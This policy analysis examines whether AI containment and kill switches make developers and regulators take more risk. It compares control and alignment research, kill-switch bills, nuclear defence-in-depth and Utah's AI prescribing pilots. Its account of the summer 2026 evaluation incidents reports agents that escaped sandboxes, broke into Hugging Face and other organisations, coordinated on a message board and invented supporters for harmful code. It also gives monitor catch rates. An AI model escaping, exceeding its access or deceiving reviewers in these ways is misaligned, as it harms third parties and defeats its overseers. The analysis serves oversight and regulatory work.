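The *Superintelligence 13* guide warns that a well-contained AI could be overtaken by an uncontained one as soon as another developer is less careful. A kill switch has this weakness because it only affects the system it is attached to. But careless developers need chips and repair workers as much as careful ones do. General dependence on human labour therefore applies to every developer's systems, an advantage that neither a kill switch nor one company's alignment work can offer. However, nobody has shown how people around the world would coordinate a refusal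 to work.

### Whether containment takes effort away from alignment

A company could maintain its containment well and still become less safe, if having containment made it easier to carry on without solving alignment. Two essays from 2025 raise a similar worry about AI control, which is research that tries to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Like containment, control relies on monitoring and restrictions.

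In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes from later, more powerful systems. He expects a company to get safely through an early stage, decide that it can handle the next one, and go ahead without solving the harder problem. He also suspects that some managers would want their alignment team mainly to make the project look safe. One reader thought control could either buy time to solve the real problem or hide it until it was too late, but had no prediction about which.

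In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit thinks control probably takes some resources away from alignment, but he is more concerned about how companies would describe the incidents it prevented. He expects vague statements that "our safety systems performed as designed", because a company has strong reasons to hide how serious an averted incident was. The public and the government would then have less reason to demand better alignment.

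In the discussion under the essay, Kulveit compares such a safeguard to a dam that holds back ten-year floods but not fifty-year ones. As with levees, people may feel safe enough to build near the river. Another commenter objects that the argument means leaving today's houses to flood because of what others might build later. A third expects companies that look for misbehaviour to find more evidence of danger than companies that don't. Kulveit says he isn't making a general argument against boxing.

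The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the reasoning further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving her the chalk is a bad idea because she will still fall, but from higher up. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and grows more powerful in the meantime, a safety measure that postpones the first failure could make that failure worse. They doubt that safety measures can become good enough to escape this problem, since every measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator or a device for shutting off the power.

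Suppose a system has one dangerous fault a year, and the harm each fault can do doubles annually, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and then 8. A barrier stops the first three faults but not the fourth, so the total harm is 8. Without the barrier, the four faults would do 15 units of harm. The barrier makes things worse only if, without it, one of the first three faults would have persuaded people to stop or repair the system. Stopping after the first would have kept the total at 1, and stopping after the third would have kept it at 7.

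Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion, like Kulveit's, therefore depends partly on whether people would learn from a small disaster. Kulveit cites aviation, where fatal accidents led to serious regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful, and in *Will there be warning shots?* they describe the response to AI systems that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug", though they accept that these incidents happened in the least worrying way possible. Accidents in other industries have led to very different amounts of reform, so it would be reckless to go without a barrier in the hope that people would learn from a failure. They could also learn from the three faults that the barrier stopped, if the company told somebody about them.

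Neither Wentworth nor Kulveit measures how much money or staff containment takes from alignment. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, replied to Wentworth that preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seems robustly good. He saw no reason to give control less than about 20 percent of safety effort. He doesn't claim that control is a complete plan, and its proponents have written that they expect to need alignment, or something else that goes beyond outside restrictions, for vastly superhuman systems.

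Another reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* tried to calculate how to divide the effort. The reader assumed that early systems have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and later ones a 99 percent chance, and that each billion dollars multiplies the odds of surviving one stage by about 2.7. The reader concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions.

But on the same figures, the first billion dollars is much better spent on alignment. The overall chance of survival starts at 0.9 percent. Spending a billion on control, which helps with the early systems, raises it to 0.96 percent, while spending it on alignment, which helps with the later ones, raises it to 2.4 percent. If both stages had the same risk, the two kinds of spending would be equally valuable. The disagreement about where to put effort is therefore mostly about which stage is more dangerous, and a regulator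 judging a single system is usually concerned with the earlier, more manageable danger.

### The case for partial containment

The critics mostly reject the idea that containment alone could be enough forever. That leaves a strong case for using it for a limited time or with a limited system.

People already know how to build physical barriers, whereas nobody can reliably align an advanced AI system. If a system has no way to cause a catastrophe, its developers can use it without first solving alignment. They can also test a barrier directly. A drill can show whether a switch shuts down a data centre, but a system that behaves well in an alignment test may do so only because it detected the test.

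Containment can also improve in small steps. Blocking half of the routes to a disaster usually helps, whereas an almost aligned system could still be very dangerous if it were powerful enough and the remaining error were in the wrong place. This comparison somewhat favours containment, because better alignment also tends to reduce ordinary misbehaviour, and a determined adversary may use a route that is still open. But partial containment does reduce harm from accidental faults.

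Containment also gives people more time to work on alignment. The *Superintelligence 13* guide compares limiting an AI's capabilities to slowing down research, which helps while people look for a better solution but is not a solution itself. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since a contained AI might be almost as useful as an aligned one, or might help people reach a more stable situation. Alignment researchers need containment in any case, because testing a powerful system with unknown goals could be dangerous outside a secure environment. The delay achieves much less if the developer spends the extra time on a more capable model instead.

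Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the most optimistic account of what barriers could achieve. They hypothesize that practical safeguards can work even against a superintelligence, because it would still be subject to physics and to the mathematical limits on computation. They want safeguards that "deny, delay, and expose" what a malicious system does, so that people have time to respond, though they don't expect containment to be perfect.

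In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a secret message that one person sends to another. As AIvan gets more capable, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, AIvan cannot work out which of the possible messages of that length they sent, however intelligent it becomes.

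This shows that some barriers don't weaken as the attacker gets smarter, but protecting a secret message is an unusually favourable case. There is no proof that a tired engineer will notice a false reading, and a country has thousands of power stations, water plants and laboratories to protect. Human attackers have already defeated some of the proposed measures. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site even though the equipment was not connected to the internet. Upgrading so much infrastructure would probably take years, which may be too long if AI advances quickly. Governments also might not pay for it until they took the danger seriously.

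Hardening is still worth trying. A water plant that can resist a misaligned AI system can also resist criminals and hostile states, whichever company's AI they use. Aligning one company's model does not protect against another model that somebody has deliberately trained to attack. Acting early also matters. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably counter a rogue AI that has already copied itself around the world, and that some of them would severely disrupt essential services.

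### When six weeks of testing might be enough

Containment can stand in for alignment when the worst thing a system could do inside its barrier is tolerable, even if the system were trying to cause harm. Many simple machines, such as thermostats, meet this standard. A superintelligence that designs new technology almost certainly would not, because people could not tell what its designs would do.

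The grid agent is somewhere in between. Automatic limits at each power station would block the most extreme instructions, but the agent could still cause a blackout with a series of instructions that each looked acceptable. The company would have to show that no permitted combination could do serious damage, even when several lines were out for repair. It would also have to show that the agent couldn't change the limits or act through another system, such as the software that sends out work orders.

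If the company could show all that, six weeks of alignment testing might be reasonable for this agent in this role, because the safety of the grid would no longer depend much on the agent's goals. Even a well-drilled crew with a switch doesn't provide the same assurance, because it limits how long the agent can do harm but not how much harm it can do before somebody notices.

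## Looking for signs that AI developers and regulators have relaxed other safeguards

Most of the evidence that a safeguard makes people bolder comes from cars, reactors and mathematical models. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action on the internet during tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, and US legislators proposed kill-switch laws. Any of these events could be a sign that people are relying too much on a last barrier, but they could also have other explanations, so a reviewer should decide what would count as a sign before looking for one.

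### What would count as evidence

Showing risk compensation requires evidence that a change added risk and that the change was made because of a barrier. A company might have dropped a safeguard, raised the threshold at which one applies, or deployed a system more widely. The link to the barrier is a statement that it made the change acceptable, preferably in a document written before anything went wrong. The presence of both a barrier and risky conduct isn't enough, because a company with a kill switch may be rushing its testing for another reason, such as a rival having just released a model.

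A developer that relaxes another safeguard will usually have a motive other than the barrier, such as saving money. It is still compensating if it would have kept that safeguard without the barrier. A reviewer can sometimes find out by looking at an organisation that had no such barrier.

The invented grid company easily meets this standard because it asks the regulator in its application to relax five requirements in return for keeping the switches manual. Real companies may be less open about making such a trade.

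### The incidents of summer 2026

All three organisations were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well an AI agent can break into computer systems. The results help developers decide what protections a model needs before release. Commercial models usually run with classifiers that detect and block dangerous activity, but evaluators often switch these off to see what the model can do without them.

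The agents in OpenAI's tests were supposed to have no internet access. In July 2026 they got online through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. The test's difficulty seems to have contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

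The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions stated that they weren't. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

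The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented people to support it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

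### Whether isolation led anyone to lower protections

| Organisation | Protections switched off | Internet access | Reason given | How isolation entered the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers and other safeguards used in its products | Supposed to be blocked | To measure the models' full abilities | It described the setting as highly isolated |
| Anthropic | Classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse | Supposed to be blocked, but open by mistake | The same | It considered the tests safe only if contained |
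| AISI | The developers' classifiers | Open on purpose | The same | It isolated the agents only from its own systems |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the evaluation was meant to test cyber vulnerabilities. It also called the setting "a highly isolated environment". Isolation probably made the decision easier, but OpenAI did not say it would have kept the safeguards on in a less isolated setting.

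Anthropic comes closest to meeting the standard. It explains that it runs such tests without the usual safeguards to measure the underlying model, then adds, "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." This implies that it would not knowingly have run the same tests on an open network. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which is how the test environment was set up. Both statements came after the incidents, though, and a company explaining a failure may make its earlier reasoning sound more deliberate than it was.

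AISI's test is evidence against isolation as the main reason evaluators switch off classifiers. AISI switched them off even though its agents could reach the internet, and it describes such choices as common practice in testing advanced AI. If evaluators do this with or without a closed network, they do it mostly to measure a model's abilities. The mistake AISI identifies is instead that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". US nuclear regulators made a similar mistake as reactors grew larger.

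The incidents are therefore weak evidence of risk compensation but strong evidence of false reassurance. For about three months after a model first used a network to reach the internet, Anthropic still believed the network was closed. OpenAI believed its agents could not get out, but they did. Some of the added risk may still have been worth taking, because a developer that never tested a model without its filters would know much less about what the model could do.

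All the barriers in these cases were also software. None of the three organisations justified switching off a safeguard by saying that technicians could cut the power, or that AI still needed people to run its infrastructure. The incidents show how developers treat a barrier they trust, but not that anyone has yet counted a physical chokepoint as a safeguard.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

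OpenAI's response to earlier warnings might look like risk compensation. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the software service to probe the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it and took it offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

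The staff may have let the June run continue because they trusted the sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which the agents worked. They may also have been used to strange behaviour in a test in which agents are told to attack things, which would be closer to the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice, so the decision can't count as evidence of risk compensation. The report says the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, which suggests that poor internal communication was at least part of the problem.

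In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an outside investigation for which they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They were trying to understand how the agents had behaved between June 26 and July 13, and did not resolve why staff had thought it safe to continue. A regulator looking for risk compensation would need access to the notes and messages in which people made that decision.

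### What the risk reports count

Some developers publish risk reports explaining why they consider the danger from their models acceptable. If a developer relied on physical chokepoints, its risk report would be a natural place to say so. It might argue, for example, that a misaligned model could do only limited harm because people still run the power stations.

Anthropic highlights different safeguards. It says that its August 2026 report covers monitoring of its internal coding agents, sandboxes, classifiers and automated review of changes to its infrastructure. An earlier report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, also relied on automated monitoring, according to Axios. These descriptions could leave out a minor argument, so they are only weak evidence that Anthropic does not count AI's dependence on people as a safeguard.

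A risk report can also create false reassurance about monitoring. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50 percent of malicious behaviour. The company tested it on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. If it caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, the average chance of catching an attack in a single trial was between 23 and 47 percent. An official who took 50 percent as the chance of stopping a real attack would overestimate it, possibly by a factor of two.

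METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Publishing such results helps regulators judge how much to rely on the monitoring.

### How developers reacted

The developers mostly responded to the incidents by adding safeguards, which is the opposite of risk compensation. OpenAI imposed stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that drove most of the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company quarantined the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and delayed some training of its most advanced systems.

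Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default in these tests.

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris argued that even catching an AI system trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it, especially if the system was doing very valuable work. OpenAI did stop using the model that had done most of the damage, so his prediction was too pessimistic in this case. But before the break-in became public, OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions and let the evaluations continue, which fits his prediction better.

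The comparison is a weak test of his argument, because the model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so OpenAI lost relatively little by giving it up. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part in the break-in, and OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* describes it as plausible that a developer would keep using a model it had caught scheming, but put far more of its resources into reducing the danger.

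In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was already building stronger sandboxes and expanding its monitoring. If it had been relaxing other safeguards in response, it could have cited these improvements and released the model anyway. This is the best evidence that a developer did not treat containment as a substitute for alignment, though OpenAI also had its reputation to consider so soon after the break-in. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

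Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, also in September, is weaker evidence because it was only a statement. Anthropic had already said in August that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The company's actions earlier in the year are stronger evidence. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

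Both companies have since resumed some of the work they paused. Anthropic says it is running its internal cybersecurity evaluations again with new protections, including a classifier that can block an attempted escape and end the test. Anthropic is using these protections to justify wider use of AI, but only to return to what it was doing before the pause. It would be risk compensation if Anthropic used the classifier to justify riskier tests than it had run before.

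OpenAI's new monitoring could lead to this kind of risk compensation. Software reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, so that it wouldn't keep running just because an employee missed an alert.

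OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this encouraging estimate after studying the incident closely, and the system may do worse against behaviour it hasn't seen. A manager who remembers the estimate but not these limits could approve a riskier test than the evidence supports.

### Kill-switch bills

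Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. According to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), companies had no duty to keep any means of shutting their models down.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to stop an AI model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. If a serious incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying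 it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Nothing in the kill switch bill relaxes or replaces another safety requirement. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents it alongside two other House bills. One would require risk-management plans and audits before companies release their most advanced models, and the other would make developers report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, so supporters want the kill switch as an additional safeguard. According to DW, the company would shut down the model through technical steps, not a physical device, so the bill does not rely on people at substations.

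The bill could still create false reassurance, because it may not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. The Secretary could order a shutdown only for incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a system to find its faults. OpenAI could argue that the break-in happened during structured testing, so the Secretary could not have ordered a shutdown. The government might reply that the exception no longer applies once agents have escaped onto the internet, but the bill doesn't settle this.

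The bill also doesn't explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown. Officials would have to verify that a company had obeyed an order, but only after an incident had begun. The Secretary would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, which might recommend drills. Until a company holds a drill, a regulator has little reason to trust its kill switch more than the unconnected emergency button at Buncefield.

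It is uncertain whether Congress will pass AI kill-switch legislation. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Paul stopped a bill in the Senate in September because of its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that by late November Lieu was the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted shutdown powers passed before the new Congress took over.

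*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft Senate bill, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight. If Congress overrode them, some companies could end up with fewer duties, even though the government had gained the power to block unsafe models.

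This would be risk compensation if legislators gave up the state rules because the federal government could now block a dangerous model. It is at least as likely that they wanted a single national standard, a reason they would have had without the new power. A reviewer could check the committee reports and debates for arguments that the state rules were unnecessary because the federal government could step in at the end.

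### Political statements and public opinion

Politicians may also reassure people without changing any rule. Axios quotes President Trump as saying of rogue machines that we "always have something to stop them". That is true only if a last-resort safeguard exists and works, which is far from certain for a system that has copied itself to other hardware. But believing in the safeguard isn't enough to show risk compensation. In June, his administration had ordered agencies to create a process for reviewing the most advanced models before release. If officials later dropped that process because they thought somebody could always stop a dangerous model, that would be a sign of compensation.

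Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". He was asking for a way to slow down, though some research on anti-lock brakes suggests that trusting the brakes can lead people to drive faster.

The American public doesn't seem to have been falsely reassured about AI. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cites a poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Frazier also warns that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Worried voters may make it harder for politicians to present a switch as a substitute for other rules.

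### Indicators a regulator could track

Regulators can look for changes in a company's behaviour, since they will rarely find a document in which it openly trades one safeguard for another. They also need to consider innocent explanations for any changes they find.

| Indicator | Possible sign of compensation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for relaxing a requirement | The company cites its shutdown system and has no new test results | The system has become strong enough to justify the change |
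| Time spent testing each model | It falls after the company installs a barrier | Better tools find faults more quickly |
| Share of alerts that staff dismiss | It rises after a successful shutdown drill | The monitoring produces more false alarms |
| Protections switched off during tests | More capable models run with fewer protections | Evaluators need to measure a new ability |
| Date of the last barrier test | The company has replaced the model several times since | The new models are hardly more capable |
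| Time from the first unauthorised action to a complete stop | It rises while staff say the kill switch will cope | Newer models hide their actions better |

Dismissed alerts are especially useful evidence because they could reveal carelessness that a written policy would not. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This doesn't show that the reviewers were relying on another safeguard. A regulator would learn more by checking whether such mistakes became more common after the company added a new safeguard.

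The measured time to stop a system depends on when measurement starts and ends. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on July 28, but the unauthorised activity had begun on July 25. OpenAI staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work using the family of models behind most of the break-in, but they found and stopped another version on July 29. A regulator should measure from the first unauthorised action until somebody has confirmed that no copy is still running.

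These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the grid company's staff dismiss 20 percent of alerts before its blocking switch passes a drill and 35 percent afterwards. At a similar company without a switch, the share rises from 20 to 22 percent over the same period. The switch might account for 13 points of the 15-point increase. If each company had only a hundred alerts in each period, chance could easily produce a gap that size, but with a thousand, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The regulator can make this comparison only if it starts counting before the company installs the switch.

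## Writing approval rules that keep other safeguards in place

A regulator who finds that a company has become careless can do little about it unless the approval already specifies what the company must keep doing. An approval should therefore state how much credit the company gets for its last line of defence and what would end that credit. A company's board could adopt most of these rules itself, but it would need outsiders to run the tests.

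### How much credit to give

The simplest rule is to give no safety credit for the last barrier. The regulator still requires the barrier, but judges the other safeguards as if the barrier didn't exist. Suppose the regulator will accept one blackout a century. The other safeguards must meet that limit by themselves. If the last barrier is a switch that fails one time in ten, it would reduce the true rate to one blackout in a thousand years. An error about the switch can't lead to a riskier approval, because the approval doesn't depend on the switch. But the rule also forbids some sensible trades. If the switch really worked 99 times in 100, the small remaining risk might not justify a long extra trial.

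A second option is partial credit, where the regulator counts only the reliability shown in drills, and only for the kind of fault they tested. A switch that failed 26 percent of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about one time in twenty, so after ten clean drills a careful regulator would assume a 26 percent failure rate. Ruling out a 10 percent failure rate to the same standard takes 29 clean drills, or almost two and a half years of monthly drills.

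Partial credit gives the company a reason to build a good barrier rather than just any barrier. But it still lets the company add risk, and drills that simulate accidents reveal little about a system that is trying to avoid shutdown.

The regulator could also cap what a system may control, or how capable it may be, however good its safeguards are. As in Trammell's model, the company then can't keep offsetting better safeguards with more risk. Authority is easier to cap than capability because an inspector can check which power stations accept an agent's instructions, while a capability test may miss something the system can do. But a cap can keep people from using a system that would have been safe, and the company will keep asking the regulator to raise the cap.

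### Conditions for keeping the credit

If a regulator requires separate evidence of alignment, a company can't use its switch to excuse a bad test result. A bad result should be a reason to refuse approval, but a good result is only modest evidence of alignment, since the system may have behaved well only because it detected the test.

Credit should expire on a fixed date, and sooner if the company replaces the AI model, adds backup power or automates the crew's work. This rule accounts for physical chokepoints weakening as machines take over. But by the expiry date, a region may depend so heavily on the system that officials renew the credit regardless of the evidence. The date is credible only if people who can do the work without the system are still available then.

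Unannounced drills can reveal a forgotten generator or an untrained night shift. They also interrupt service, and a badly planned one could cause a blackout. An inspector could limit the disruption and risk by running most drills at a single power station and stopping the whole system only once a year.

Published failure rates help residents, customers and insurers judge the switch for themselves. But they may also help attackers, and a company that tests its switch severely will look worse than one that hardly tests it. The regulator should publish the number and difficulty of the tests alongside the rate, and withhold details that would show how to defeat the switch.

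### How nuclear regulators treat independent barriers

In the 1960s, US nuclear regulators let a containment building compensate for a site near a city. They now discourage that kind of trade-off. Under the NRC definition that Nuclear Engineering International reproduces, safety must not be "wholly dependent on any single element" of a plant.

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how a plant's owner can justify a change to its licence. It is guidance, so an owner may make the case in another way. It describes four layers of protection:

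1. The plant's design withstands hazards and rarely lets trouble start.
2. If trouble does start, other equipment prevents serious damage to the reactor core.
3. If the core is damaged anyway, containment holds the radioactive material.
4. If some escapes, a thinly populated site and emergency plans protect the public.

A change should not significantly weaken any layer of protection. A calculation of overall risk can support the change but can't be the only argument for it, because engineers can calculate the risk only from failures they have thought of. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory let nuclear plant owners drop every measure not needed for adequate protection. It chose to allow only small increases in risk, partly because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. That reasoning applies more strongly to AI, where regulators have far less experience.

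Engineers generally design the physical barriers so that the complete failure of one doesn't disable the next. According to the guidance, this isn't always possible. For example, some emergency pumps may need the pressure that builds up inside the containment building during an accident. An owner who counts on that pressure assumes the building will hold, so a leak could weaken both containment and cooling. The grid case has a similar weakness because the crews' work orders depend on the agent's schedule.

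Owners can still make some trades:

- They can weaken one defence against a shared cause of failure if they add another.
- They can take equipment out of service for short periods, within set limits.
- They can combine several changes in one request, but shouldn't offset extra risk from likely events with less risk from rare ones.
- They can use staff procedures to make up for weaker equipment, as long as they don't rely on them too much. The NRC prefers engineered systems, and may consider it excessive to replace one with a human procedure.

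The grid company's request fits this guidance poorly. It would weaken testing, the trial, human approval and monitoring in exchange for a human procedure. Everyday faults would be more likely to get through, and the crew would be useful only in a rare emergency.

The newest US rules rely more on calculation. Part 53, an optional way to license new reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. Applicants use systematic risk evaluations instead of designing for fixed assumptions, such as the failure of any single component, according to Perkins Coie, another law firm. But they must still show defence in depth, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the accidents they analyse must include combinations of equipment failures and human errors.

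An AI regulator would need to define "defence in depth" before using the phrase. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner et al., 2016) found that people in the nuclear field had not always used it consistently. When the NRC invited comments on a draft of its guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected that its tests might be too prescriptive. For AI, vague tests would be worse than prescriptive ones, because a company could describe almost any set of safeguards as defence in depth. The regulator should name each layer in its approval and state how much the company may weaken it.

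### Utah's plan for withdrawing doctors in stages

A regulator can also announce in advance when human checks will loosen. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports in Becker's Hospital Review that physician oversight has three stages. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes them:

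| Stage | What the AI system does | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 prescriptions | Proposes a treatment | Check each one before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Issues the prescription | Review each one afterwards |
| After that | Issues the prescription | Review a sample afterwards |

The pilot also restricts the system's authority to mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to twelve months unless the parties extend it. Nolla can't use the agreement to offer other services, and any change to its safety plan needs written approval.

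Announcing the stages makes it harder for a company to drop a check quietly. But the number of prescriptions alone is weak evidence that a system is ready for the next stage. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. Even if they found none in the first 500, it could be 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, since one bad prescription harms one patient, who can usually stop using the cream, but not for an AI agent on a power grid, where a single rare fault could black out a region.

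An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how much a sample can miss. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the system's renewal recommendations in the first five months. At that rate, physicians who reviewed 1,000 recommended renewals would disagree with about 90, and a 10 percent sample would catch about nine of those. Not every disagreement is a dangerous error, and the figures come from a small number of cases reviewed by the company's own physicians. Utah has started an independent review.

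In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending that pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board. According to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Physicians were still checking the system's renewals at that point, but this couldn't make later phases safe once most of those checks had ended. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

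Utah has since drafted a law that defines human review more strictly. Under the draft, a clinician must evaluate each output before it reaches the patient and have the authority to reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five things that would not count:

- checking a sample
- checking after the patient has received the output
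- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the reviewer too many outputs, too little time or too little information

Nolla's second and third stages would fail this definition. The draft would allow systems that work without such review only under a temporary agreement with the state. This is sensible because officials can allow an experiment without pretending that a person is checking each decision.

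The grid company's proposals would also fail this test. Checking one instruction in fifty leaves the other forty-nine unchecked, and with a substation crew, every instruction goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Having human schedulers approve each large instruction would pass, as long as they had enough time and information to refuse.

### Making the developer pay

Liability gives a developer a reason to care about harm to others. Utah's agreement bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its legal liability for harm caused by the AI system's outputs. The draft law would prevent any such agreement from waiving malpractice liability. It would also let a patient harmed by a system that acts before a clinician's review recover the full amount from any one of those who control the system.

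Where no such rules apply, it isn't clear who would pay for harm the AI causes. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a commentator who says Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems its AI causes. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't settled whether the company behind such a system has the same responsibility as a doctor. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Insurance could weaken the company's incentive to be careful, unless the insurer inspects the safeguards and charges more when they are poor.

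Liability also has limits as a safety rule. It can't correct a company's mistaken belief that its switch works, and a blackout affecting four million people could cost more than the company owns.

A grid regulator that copied the wording of Utah's draft would create another problem. The draft counts anyone with the "practical ability" to disable an autonomous system as one of its controllers. A utility that agreed to hold a kill switch could then become liable for everything the agent did, and would have good reason to refuse it. It would be better to make the utility liable for failing to use the switch when ordered to, and leave the developer liable for the agent.

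### Objections to withholding credit

Companies have less reason to build a barrier if they get no credit for it, which is a serious objection where safety measures are voluntary. The NRC says its staff faced a similar question and proposed specifying when the agency could credit voluntary industry measures and how closely it should oversee them.

Where a company needs approval, however, the regulator can require the barrier. It can also reward the company with money instead of permission to take more risk. For example, a grid regulator might let the company recover the cost of the switch through its fees. Some companies would still abandon their projects, and the public would lose any benefits. Partial credit makes most sense when those benefits are large, the drills are good and the regulator can easily reverse the concession.

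Another worry is that withholding credit means understating how reliable a good safeguard is so that people stay careful. That would be dishonest, and it might not work. Staff who watched a supposedly unreliable switch pass every drill would have good reason to doubt the regulator's next warning. Staff who believed the low reliability figure might also hesitate to use the switch in an emergency.

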